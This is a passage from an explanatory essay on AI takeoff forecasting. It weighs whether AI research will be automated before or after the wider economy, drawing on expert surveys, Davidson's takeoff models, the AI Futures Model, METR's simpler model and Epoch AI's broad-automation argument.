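The tables also simplify by showing only the rates at which growth would eventually settle. Suppose AI suddenly takes over 60% of research tasks but at first gets no more done than the people it replaces. Software growth would start at 0.31 a year and take about four years to reach 1.0, half its final rate, because a large stock of past research has to double before software improves much. This delay makes the early part of a research-first takeoff slower than the table suggests.

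The rise in f itself has the opposite effect. When AI takes over a task, it replaces a small human workforce with an AI one that may be much larger. While f is rising, this adds a term to the growth of research input, equal to the yearly rise in f times ln(C/L), with C and L both measured in researchers. If AI supplies 100 times as much research labour as people do and f rises by 0.1 a year, this term is 0.46. At f = 0.4, growth in the number of people and chips contributes only 0.35 in total.

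*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by the research group Forethought, treats this initial boost separately from the later effect of r. In the paper's model, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, when AI that can do all AI research comes into use.

Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy includes a simpler model in which AI's help keeps growing. The distance to full automation starts at 1, and without AI's help progress covers it at a constant speed of 1. With AI's help, the speed is 1 divided by the distance left, so it doubles by the halfway point. The last 80% of the distance takes 0.32 units of time instead of 0.8, the same 2.5-fold speedup as in the full simulation. The multiplier in the worked example has the same form, because it equals 0.8 divided by the distance between f and 0.8.

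Finally, the example takes the growth of physical compute as fixed, but AI would also help to design chips, which would make growth faster. Davidson notes that software and hardware research together could sustain a loop even if neither could do so alone, though the loop would be delayed while factories made the new chips. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a network of sectors in which research in one raises the productivity of research in others. In its model, automating research tasks makes explosive growth more likely by offsetting diminishing returns and by strengthening the links between sectors.

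## The view that AI research would be automated last

AI researchers used to expect something close to the economy-first case in the worked example, where AI spreads through other industries while people still do most AI research. In surveys from 2016 to 2023, they predicted that machines would be able to drive trucks, serve in shops and perform surgery before being able to replace an AI researcher. On that view, the software loop adds little until late in takeoff, and effective compute grows mainly because people spend more on chips.

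### Why research looked like the hardest job

AI learns a job most easily from many examples and quick, clear feedback. An insurer has millions of past claims, each with a recorded decision, and mistakes on new claims usually become apparent fairly soon. For a research project, AI has no past examples of the same work to learn from, because the aim is to find out something nobody knows. Finding out whether the idea was good may also take months.

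Errors also accumulate over long projects. If AI gets each step right 99% of the time and never fixes a mistake, it finishes a ten-step job correctly about 90% of the time, but a 500-step project less than 1% of the time. People get through long projects by noticing that something has gone wrong and changing the plan, so AI would need that skill too.

Research also requires judgement. AI companies have more ideas than they have computing power to test, so their progress depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. Taste is hard to learn from published work because papers rarely describe the experiments that researchers decided not to run.

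Another argument follows almost from the definition of AI research, which is the work of getting machines to do what they can't yet do. As long as machines can't do some job, there is AI research left to do. But this shows only that the research would continue until every other job was automated, and AI might be doing that research.

The arguments from feedback, length and judgement are better, though they apply more to some parts of a researcher's job than to others. Coding an experiment that a colleague has already designed, for example, can take hours rather than months, and tests quickly reveal many of the mistakes.

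### Where research sits on Moravec's landscape

Moravec's picture of rising water, which Davidson used to explain the automation curve, originally placed research-like skills quite low. In the 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec put arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people find them easy even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently and feels hard mainly because people aren't built for it.

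The physicist Max Tegmark redrew the landscape in the book *Life 3.0* (2017), placing science and AI design on high ground, among the tasks that are hard for machines. Tegmark also pointed out that AI design differs from the other tasks because machines that can do it can improve AI themselves.

AI researchers' forecasts in 2016 looked more like Tegmark's landscape than Moravec's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that survey respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in about 6 years. They expected AI to take 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and 43 years to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals.

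### What the surveys asked and found

That survey drew 352 responses, a 21% response rate, from people who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a repeat of the survey by the research group AI Impacts, which drew 738 responses (17%) from people who had published at the same two conferences. The 2023 round covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 responses (15%).

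In each round, some of the respondents predicted when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. An occupation counts as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore intrinsically human aspects of jobs, such as being accepted as a jury member. Respondents then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable, and predicted when all occupations would be, a milestone called "full automation of labor" in the surveys. A separate question was about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

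*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the survey rounds. The dates below are when respondents' combined forecasts reach a 50% chance. The last column uses only the half of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and it trims extreme answers, so it doesn't exactly match the change in the combined dates.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
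|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 | No clear change |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | About 2034 | 3.5 years earlier |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | 6 years earlier |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | After surgeon, before 2116 | 22 years earlier |
| All tasks | 2061 | 2047 | 12 years earlier |
| All occupations | 2138 | 2116 | 38 years earlier |

In both years, respondents expected AI researcher to be the last of the four occupations to be automated. Similarly, when asked in 2023 which jobs would be automated last, 91 people named a computing or mathematical occupation and 77 named one in the sciences, compared with 56 for healthcare and 49 for management. Respondents may have understood the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's, or they may have overrated the difficulties of their own. They also seem to have found the question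 about AI researchers hard, since they skipped it more often than any other in the 2023 survey.

The forecast dates are unreliable. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI research to be automated in 109 years but all occupations in 104, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation. The comparison also mixes physical and cognitive difficulty, because driving, surgery and shop work all involve physical work. The economy pool in Davidson's model contains only cognitive tasks, so a survey that compared AI researchers with accountants or lawyers would have been a better test.

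### Tasks, occupations and the framing effect

Respondents in 2023 put the dates in the last two rows of the table about 70 years apart, even though AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random. The dates should be nearly the same, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or come close. The forum post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* adds that the dates for occupations vary much more from one survey to the next.

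The mismatch also appears in forecasts about AI research. In a preprint with the same title as the journal article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey's forecasts for individual research tasks. Respondents gave even odds that by 2042 AI could take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference, and that by 2047 it could do every task. But they expected AI researchers to keep their jobs longer than surgeons would.

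Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after the ones about particular jobs, and thinking through a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further off. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not "task", or that they may have given the date when society would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

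A rough check supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for all tasks than to the 93 years they gave for all occupations, although some tasks could lag well behind the median area.

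Smaller changes in wording matter too. People asked for probabilities by fixed years gave a 50% chance that all tasks would be automated within 34 years, while those asked for years at fixed probabilities gave the same chance within 17 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers about tasks and occupations. In the combined forecast, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, according to the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, which quotes the result.

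*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey at three AI conferences in 2018 that avoided the problem by asking only what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of them and would reach 60% in ten years. Respondents gave even odds that AI would reach 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50, so they expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as the step from 21.5% to 90%. If AI research is in the last tenth of tasks, small differences in how people read a question could move the forecast date for automating it by decades.

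Framing has much less effect on the order, and research came near the end whether the question was about tasks or jobs. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents expected only six to take more than ten years. One was wiring a new house, and the other five were working out the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, writing a new one, proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

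### Good's and Yudkowsky's objections

Long before these surveys, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that automating the design of machines would matter more than automating other work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

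This argument is compatible with AI research being automated last, because Good's machine is already better than people at everything else. The survey respondents were divided about a version of it. Their median answers were a 41–60% chance that this version is broadly correct, but only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of AI being able to do every task.

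Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) drops the condition that AI must first be better at everything. Yudkowsky asks how much AI gains by using its intelligence to improve its own design. To do this, it only has to outdo the few people who do AI research, not the whole workforce, so it might start the software loop while still unable to do other jobs, such as running a shop.

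Yudkowsky's point removes one reason to expect the wider economy to be automated before AI research. But a job can be hard to automate even if few people do it, so the arguments about feedback, long projects and judgement still need an answer.

### How expectations changed

Forecasts sometimes moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined forecast for when AI could do all tasks had moved from 2062 to 2076.

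The large change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. As the table shows, the date for AI researchers moved 22 years closer, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 35 years, while the dates for the other three occupations moved by six years or less. AI research was still last, but by a much smaller margin.

Forecast dates for general human-level or transformative AI, which Grace and colleagues collect in the 2025 article, also moved earlier. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a median of 2060 in 2021, Ajeya Cotra gave 2040 in 2022, and the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 2043 in 2023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. These forecasters were answering somewhat different questions, so the Metaculus figures are the best evidence of a trend. None of the forecasts shows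 a change in the order in which kinds of work are expected to be automated, since the expected dates could have moved earlier for all of them.

Statements about AI research in particular suggest a different order, with its automation coming years before the 2023 survey's date for truck drivers. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considered it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

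These statements can't be compared directly with the surveys. Altman gave a company's goal rather than a forecast, and AI companies benefit when investors expect fast progress. The surveys mostly reached academics, who made up 82% of respondents in 2016, and in 2023 people from industry were less likely than others to respond. Part of the apparent change may therefore be a long-standing difference between people inside the leading companies and everyone else.

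### Which parts of the argument held up

The blogger Scott Alexander opens *Through a Glass Darkly*, a look back at the 2016 survey, with the joke that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts who had to. The respondents look too cautious on competition mathematics, though. They expected AI to take 34 years to match the best Putnam entrants. Nine years later, in July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad is a different test, for school students, but it also requires full proofs of unfamiliar problems.

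This result is evidence against the idea that intellectually demanding work must be automated after routine work. Moravec's landscape was more accurate about theorem proving than the surveys were.

The arguments about long projects and the choice of problem hold up better. An Olympiad problem is precisely stated, its setters know that it has a solution, and examiners can check every step of the proof. AI companies have no list of experiments worth running, and a bad choice can use up weeks of computing time before anyone finds out.

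Choosing problems and steering long projects may well be the last parts of the job that people do, but the software loop can start before machines take them over. The survey dates are for when machines can do all of an AI researcher's work, while the loop depends on how much of it they can do before then. Even if these tasks made up a quarter of the research pool, automating the rest would at least quadruple the research done per year, before accounting for any compute bottleneck.

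## The case that AI research is automated first

Several people who build takeoff models expect AI research to be automated before the wider economy, the opposite of the order in the surveys. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that by the time AI could readily automate 20% of the economy pool, it will have automated 20% to 40% of AI R&D. Automating 20% of AI R&D would make it go about 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI, and automating 40% would make it go about 1.8 times as fast. Davidson gives about a 15% chance to a speedup smaller than 1.3 times and about a 30% chance to one larger than 1.8 times.

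The reasons for expecting AI research to be automated before the wider economy concern how hard the work is for AI, what companies choose to train AI for, and how quickly they put it to use. If companies put equal effort into automating both, only difficulty would determine how far apart the two automation curves would be.

### Why research may be easier for AI

A large part of AI research is writing and running code, and the internet has an enormous amount of code for models to learn from. Coding has most of the features that Davidson says make a task suitable for AI. It resembles predicting the next piece of text, which is what language models do in their initial training. Examples are easy to collect, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Mistakes also tend to do little harm, since a bug in an experiment wastes some computing time, whereas a driving error can kill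 someone.

Automatic checking matters most for reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. One machine can score 1,440 attempts a day if the software tests take a minute to run, but only 26 research ideas a year if each idea takes a two-week experiment to evaluate.

At first, fast checking helped less than some forecasters had expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reviews arguments that AI would progress very quickly that year on easily verified programming tasks. The usual measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On tests by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, the horizon had been doubling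 about every 210 days, but in 2025 it doubled about every 135 days. Greenblatt judged this to be perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps.

Software researchers also do little physical work, but this gives research only a small advantage because Davidson's economy pool leaves out physical work too. Many cognitive tasks still depend on seeing and reacting to the physical world, and an AI that learned such a task in simulation may do it badly on a real road or in a real kitchen. An AI that does software research both trains and works on computers. Hardware research, which the Full Takeoff Model puts on the same curve, has less of this advantage because a chip has to work as a physical object.

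These features distinguish work done in text and code from other work better than they distinguish research from the wider economy. Translators, bookkeepers and web developers also work on a screen, produce many examples of their work, and get results that someone can check fairly quickly. Research taste has almost none of the features on Davidson's list. The features are therefore good evidence that AI will do a large share of research early, but much weaker evidence that it will do the last part of research before it does most office work.

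### Why companies might automate research first

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka (2025) argues that companies' priorities will largely determine the order in which AI automates different kinds of work. From about 2019 to 2023, AI improved at almost everything at once because companies trained larger and larger models on broad data from the internet. More recent gains have come from carefully chosen data and practice tasks, so AI improves most at the work that companies select. Paleka says that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI R&D, and has little reason yet to automate anything else except to earn money or attract investors and staff.

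Paleka argues that the automation of AI research should advance fairly steadily, because AI companies keep looking for ways to speed up their own researchers. A teacher or a fiction writer would see less change for a while, then a lot of change quickly once companies turned to their work. Paleka expects that, for a year or two, publicly available models will perform well below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI R&D.

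Paleka thinks companies can benefit from automating only part of a researcher's job, starting with the tasks that slow researchers down, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, fixing small failures, looking for bugs and spotting anomalies in the data. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and there are clear ways to score the results. To teach AI research taste, Paleka expects companies to train it on the full cycle from idea to code to experiment to result. This cycle gives few and late signals about which ideas were good, but automating the steps after the idea would make those signals arrive sooner.

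AI companies also know AI research firsthand. Their researchers can tell which of their own tasks are worth automating and whether the AI has done them well, and the companies can record what researchers type and train AI to imitate it. A bank could record its staff too, but someone would have to arrange it and work out what good performance looks like. AI companies' familiarity with research therefore makes it easier to try automating and gives them some useful data, but it doesn't make the hardest parts of research easier for AI to learn.

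Paleka's argument can also count against the idea that research is easy to automate. Paleka points out that delays in automating AI research are "real" in a way that delays elsewhere may not be, because companies are already trying so hard. If companies put far more effort into automating research than bookkeeping, and AI made equal progress in both, bookkeeping would be the easier of the two. And if a few more months of training would let AI do bookkeeping, then bookkeeping arguably already meets Davidson's test for a task that AI could readily automate.

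The value of AI research also rises as takeoff approaches, because faster research brings forward every later improvement. Davidson says a company close to automating AI R&D might use its best AI to build the next one instead of selling it. This is one reason Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became capable of disempowering humanity. That amount corresponds to about 6% of cognitive tasks. But new chips cost money, and Davidson expects even companies with this priority to sell some of their AI to attract investment, while other companies might specialise in selling it.

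The strongest reason to expect AI research to be automated first is that AI companies face few barriers to using AI in their own research. If AI is safe enough to deploy, Davidson expects it to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in roughly three years, but expects its actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks. Within AI R&D, use should follow ability closely. AI research would then be more automated in practice than the wider economy even if AI became able to do both sets of tasks at the same rate, and the software loop depends on the work AI actually does.

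### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) describes how takeoff might go if AI research is automated first. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The model divides the automation of software research into coding, which makes experiments faster to implement, and research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. Two milestones divide the process into three stages, but the same formulas apply throughout.

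The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Later updates define the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The December model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizon to the level an Automated Coder would need. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon gets easier.

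In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. This produces a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all AI R&D and makes human researchers obsolete. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the stage begins, and how quickly that taste improves. Automated coding helps less and less as research becomes limited by the computing power available for experiments.

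The third stage is the feedback phase, when AI improves itself without human researchers. It leads to superintelligence, which the model defines as AI that is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the fastest simulations, taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's capabilities quicker than the last. In other simulations this process dies out, and reaching superintelligence takes more computing power.

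Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls the speed at which AI's research taste improves by far the most important parameter for takeoff. Lifland's median for it was 2.1, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's was 3.0. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

### A new way to date the Automated Coder

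The time horizon proved an unreliable basis for modeling the first stage, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project therefore added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling of uplift minus one every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually capable model, which would move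 the date to late 2027. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias would affect the estimated uplift more than its growth rate.

The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The same few people chose the parameters for each method, which weakens the agreement as evidence, though they tried to choose them before seeing the results.

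The same update contains a hint that research taste may not limit AI for long. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. Choosing a research direction for a whole company rarely has a verifiable answer.

### How the forecasts moved

In December 2025, the new model's forecast for a milestone close to the Automated Coder was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the group's previous model. Most of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much partial automation speeds up research. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again. A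 third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They therefore expected AI to automate research only shortly before other office work, which fits the view that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other cognitive jobs too.

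The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. The most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

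The new dates are fragile because they depend so heavily on one assessment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the choice of benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Most of the tasks behind the estimate have clear answers, and AI learns such tasks most easily. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

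Other commentators changed their views less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At 80% reliability, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This criticism applies most to the December model, which relied on the time horizon, and less to the November forecasts, which rest more on the measured pace of progress.

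### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its forecasts depend heavily on some of them. One, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in February 2026 to see which conclusions still held with only eight parameters and deliberately cautious assumptions.

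In Kwa's model, research output depends on labour and computing power:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

As in the worked example, L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. C here is physical computing power, without the multiplier for better algorithms. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and AI's work never limits the result. This corresponds to a CES function with rho at minus infinity.

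The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power each contribute. A value of α near 0.2 is typical of Kwa's range. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour, but with α at 0.2 and computing power fixed, this raises research output only about 2.5 times.

Research output improves software, with diminishing returns as software gets better. Software multiplied by computing power gives effective compute, which determines f through an S-shaped automation curve:

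f = 1 / (1 + (E / effective compute)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and v is the speed of automation. Across Kwa's range for v, raising f, the share of research tasks AI can do, from 50% to 73% takes about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. This share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa's forecast depends mostly on existing trends continuing and doesn't require an explosive software loop. If AI could do 35% of research tasks in January 2026, and going from 50% to 73% takes a 20-fold increase in effective compute, then going from 35% to 99% takes about a six-million-fold increase. Kwa assumes that software was improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that pace, AI would reach 99% in roughly six years, in early 2032. The full model also includes slower growth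 in computing power after 2029 and faster research as AI takes over more tasks, and its median date is later in 2032.

Most simulations show 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In this model, they arrive later only if automation is slow and returns to software research also diminish strongly.

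Kwa says that building the model and writing it up took about 15 hours, and that the parameter values are educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. Testing the model on past data is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The model doesn't treat research taste separately, so Kwa regards it as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. If superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, takeoff could be faster than the model predicts. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, so the two models' similar results don't independently confirm each other.

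### Neither model has an economy pool

Both models contain only research tasks. Kwa points out that, unlike GATE, neither tracks how AI's effects on the broader economy feed back into AI progress. The modellers set the growth of computing power in advance, so AI's success or failure in other industries can't change how many chips a company buys. The AI Futures Model gives dates for AI that can do virtually all cognitive work, but it gets them by converting research ability into general ability, a step the forecasters call "very rough". The August version uses revenue, but only to gauge how capable AI is.

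Neither model could therefore show AI automating the economy first, because the modellers assume that research is what matters and work out how quickly AI would automate it. A forecast that AI will automate research in 2027 or 2032 is no evidence that research comes before other work, since AI could already have taken over half of all office jobs by then. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, the order is an explicit setting. Davidson's default favours research, but a user can reverse it and see what changes. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, that model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, according to the AI Futures Project, and GATE gives 2034.

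The model leaves out the wider economy, and the forecasters try to correct for this by judgement. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because AI would also automate chip research, chip production and the general economy. In August 2026, Halstead put a random upper limit on the length of each simulated takeoff for a similar reason. These corrections make takeoff faster once AI can do the coding, but they don't test whether AI might automate other work before coding.

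The December post also contains a cruder forecast that does consider the economy, by extrapolating the revenue of leading AI companies. That revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this forecast some weight but admits that there is "something silly" about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Taken at face value, the forecast implies that AI will earn most of the world's income at about the same time as the December model predicts AI will take over coding.

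## The case that broad automation matters more than research automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work would matter more than automating research, a claim that can't be tested in a model with no economy pool. They dispute a view common among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind describe research as the main way AI will benefit the world, and Sam Altman expects AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else".

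Erdil and Barnett also expect dramatic change, with the economy growing perhaps ten or more times as fast as it does today. But they expect it to come from AI taking over ordinary jobs in many industries over years or decades, with AI itself improving mainly because companies build more computing power. They call this a "general automation explosion". Both sides have a commercial interest in their view. Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work (Dwarkesh Podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*).

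### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett first estimate how much R&D has contributed to economic growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity (TFP) growth from 1988 to 2022. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) credit public R&D with about a quarter of TFP growth, which adds another 0.2 points. Together, these account for about half of TFP growth, which was 0.8% a year. But output per hour worked grew by 1.9% a year, and R&D accounts for only about 20% of that. About half came from workers having more equipment, and the rest includes better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

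Erdil and Barnett check these shares against US spending. Extra equipment contributed about five times as much to growth as private R&D, and the US also spends about five times as much on capital investment (about $5 trillion a year) as on private R&D (about $1 trillion).

Erdil and Barnett then compare elasticities, which measure how much output rises when one input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, roughly five times their estimate of just over 0.1 for R&D. The data might understate the effect of R&D, but they argue that labour would still have the higher elasticity even if R&D were responsible for all TFP growth. On that assumption, estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply an elasticity of about 0.3 for R&D, half the figure for labour.

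These comparisons show that automating all labour would be worth more than automating all research, but not where the first AI workers would be worth most. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Ten per cent more labour would therefore cost 20 times as much as ten per cent more research labour, but add only five times as much output. Per dollar, the extra research labour would add about four times as much output. This figure is rough because the R&D elasticity also covers equipment and the benefits of research take years to arrive.

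Companies might still use AI mainly for work other than research, because a company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit. Competitors copy its discoveries, and customers gain from lower prices. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to earn more from agents that can use ordinary office software than from models that assist biologists. This argument is weaker for AI companies' research on their own models, because a company can keep a better algorithm secret for a while and use it on every chip it owns.

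### What a researcher's job requires

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate because much of it requires more than abstract reasoning. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, such as writing papers and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified, and the other four included following safety procedures for toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed only reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence, and much of the work fell into the last two categories.

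To replace a researcher completely, AI would have to operate ordinary software, interpret images and instruments, coordinate with colleagues and keep track of a project for months. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, many of which are more routine. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it fully takes over R&D.

This is a good argument about medical research, but AI researchers don't handle toxic materials or tissue samples. The remaining obstacles to automating their work are the long projects and the need to act independently, which were also the better reasons to expect AI research to be automated last. An AI that overcame those obstacles could probably do most office jobs, but not nursing or construction. The argument is also about replacing researchers completely, and the software loop can start well before that.

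Other features of AI research could make it easier to automate than office work of similar difficulty. A research team can try a hundred ideas and keep the best one, whereas an accountant has to be right nearly every time, so an unreliable AI may be useful in research first. Testing the other 99 ideas still takes computing time, though. AI researchers are also very well paid. If early AI workers are expensive to run, companies have a reason to use them in place of their highest-paid employees.

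### Whether AI research is an exception

Erdil and Barnett accept that the software loop could make AI research a special case. If research effort were the only input, they would consider a self-sustaining loop about as likely as not. But research also needs data from experiments. Of the kinds of software they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far extra research labour could make up for a lack of them.

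Lacking a direct estimate, Erdil and Barnett use the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is about 0.7 (a rho of about −0.43). If research labour and experiments start with equal weight, even unlimited labour then raises research input only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett say that with this elasticity the software loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research may be unusual, but they consider a software-only explosion unlikely by default. Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, later called for new evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

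Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding up the research. This was a reasonable argument in early 2025, but it has been weaker since METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which tentatively attributed most of the company's faster progress to AI.

### Three separate claims

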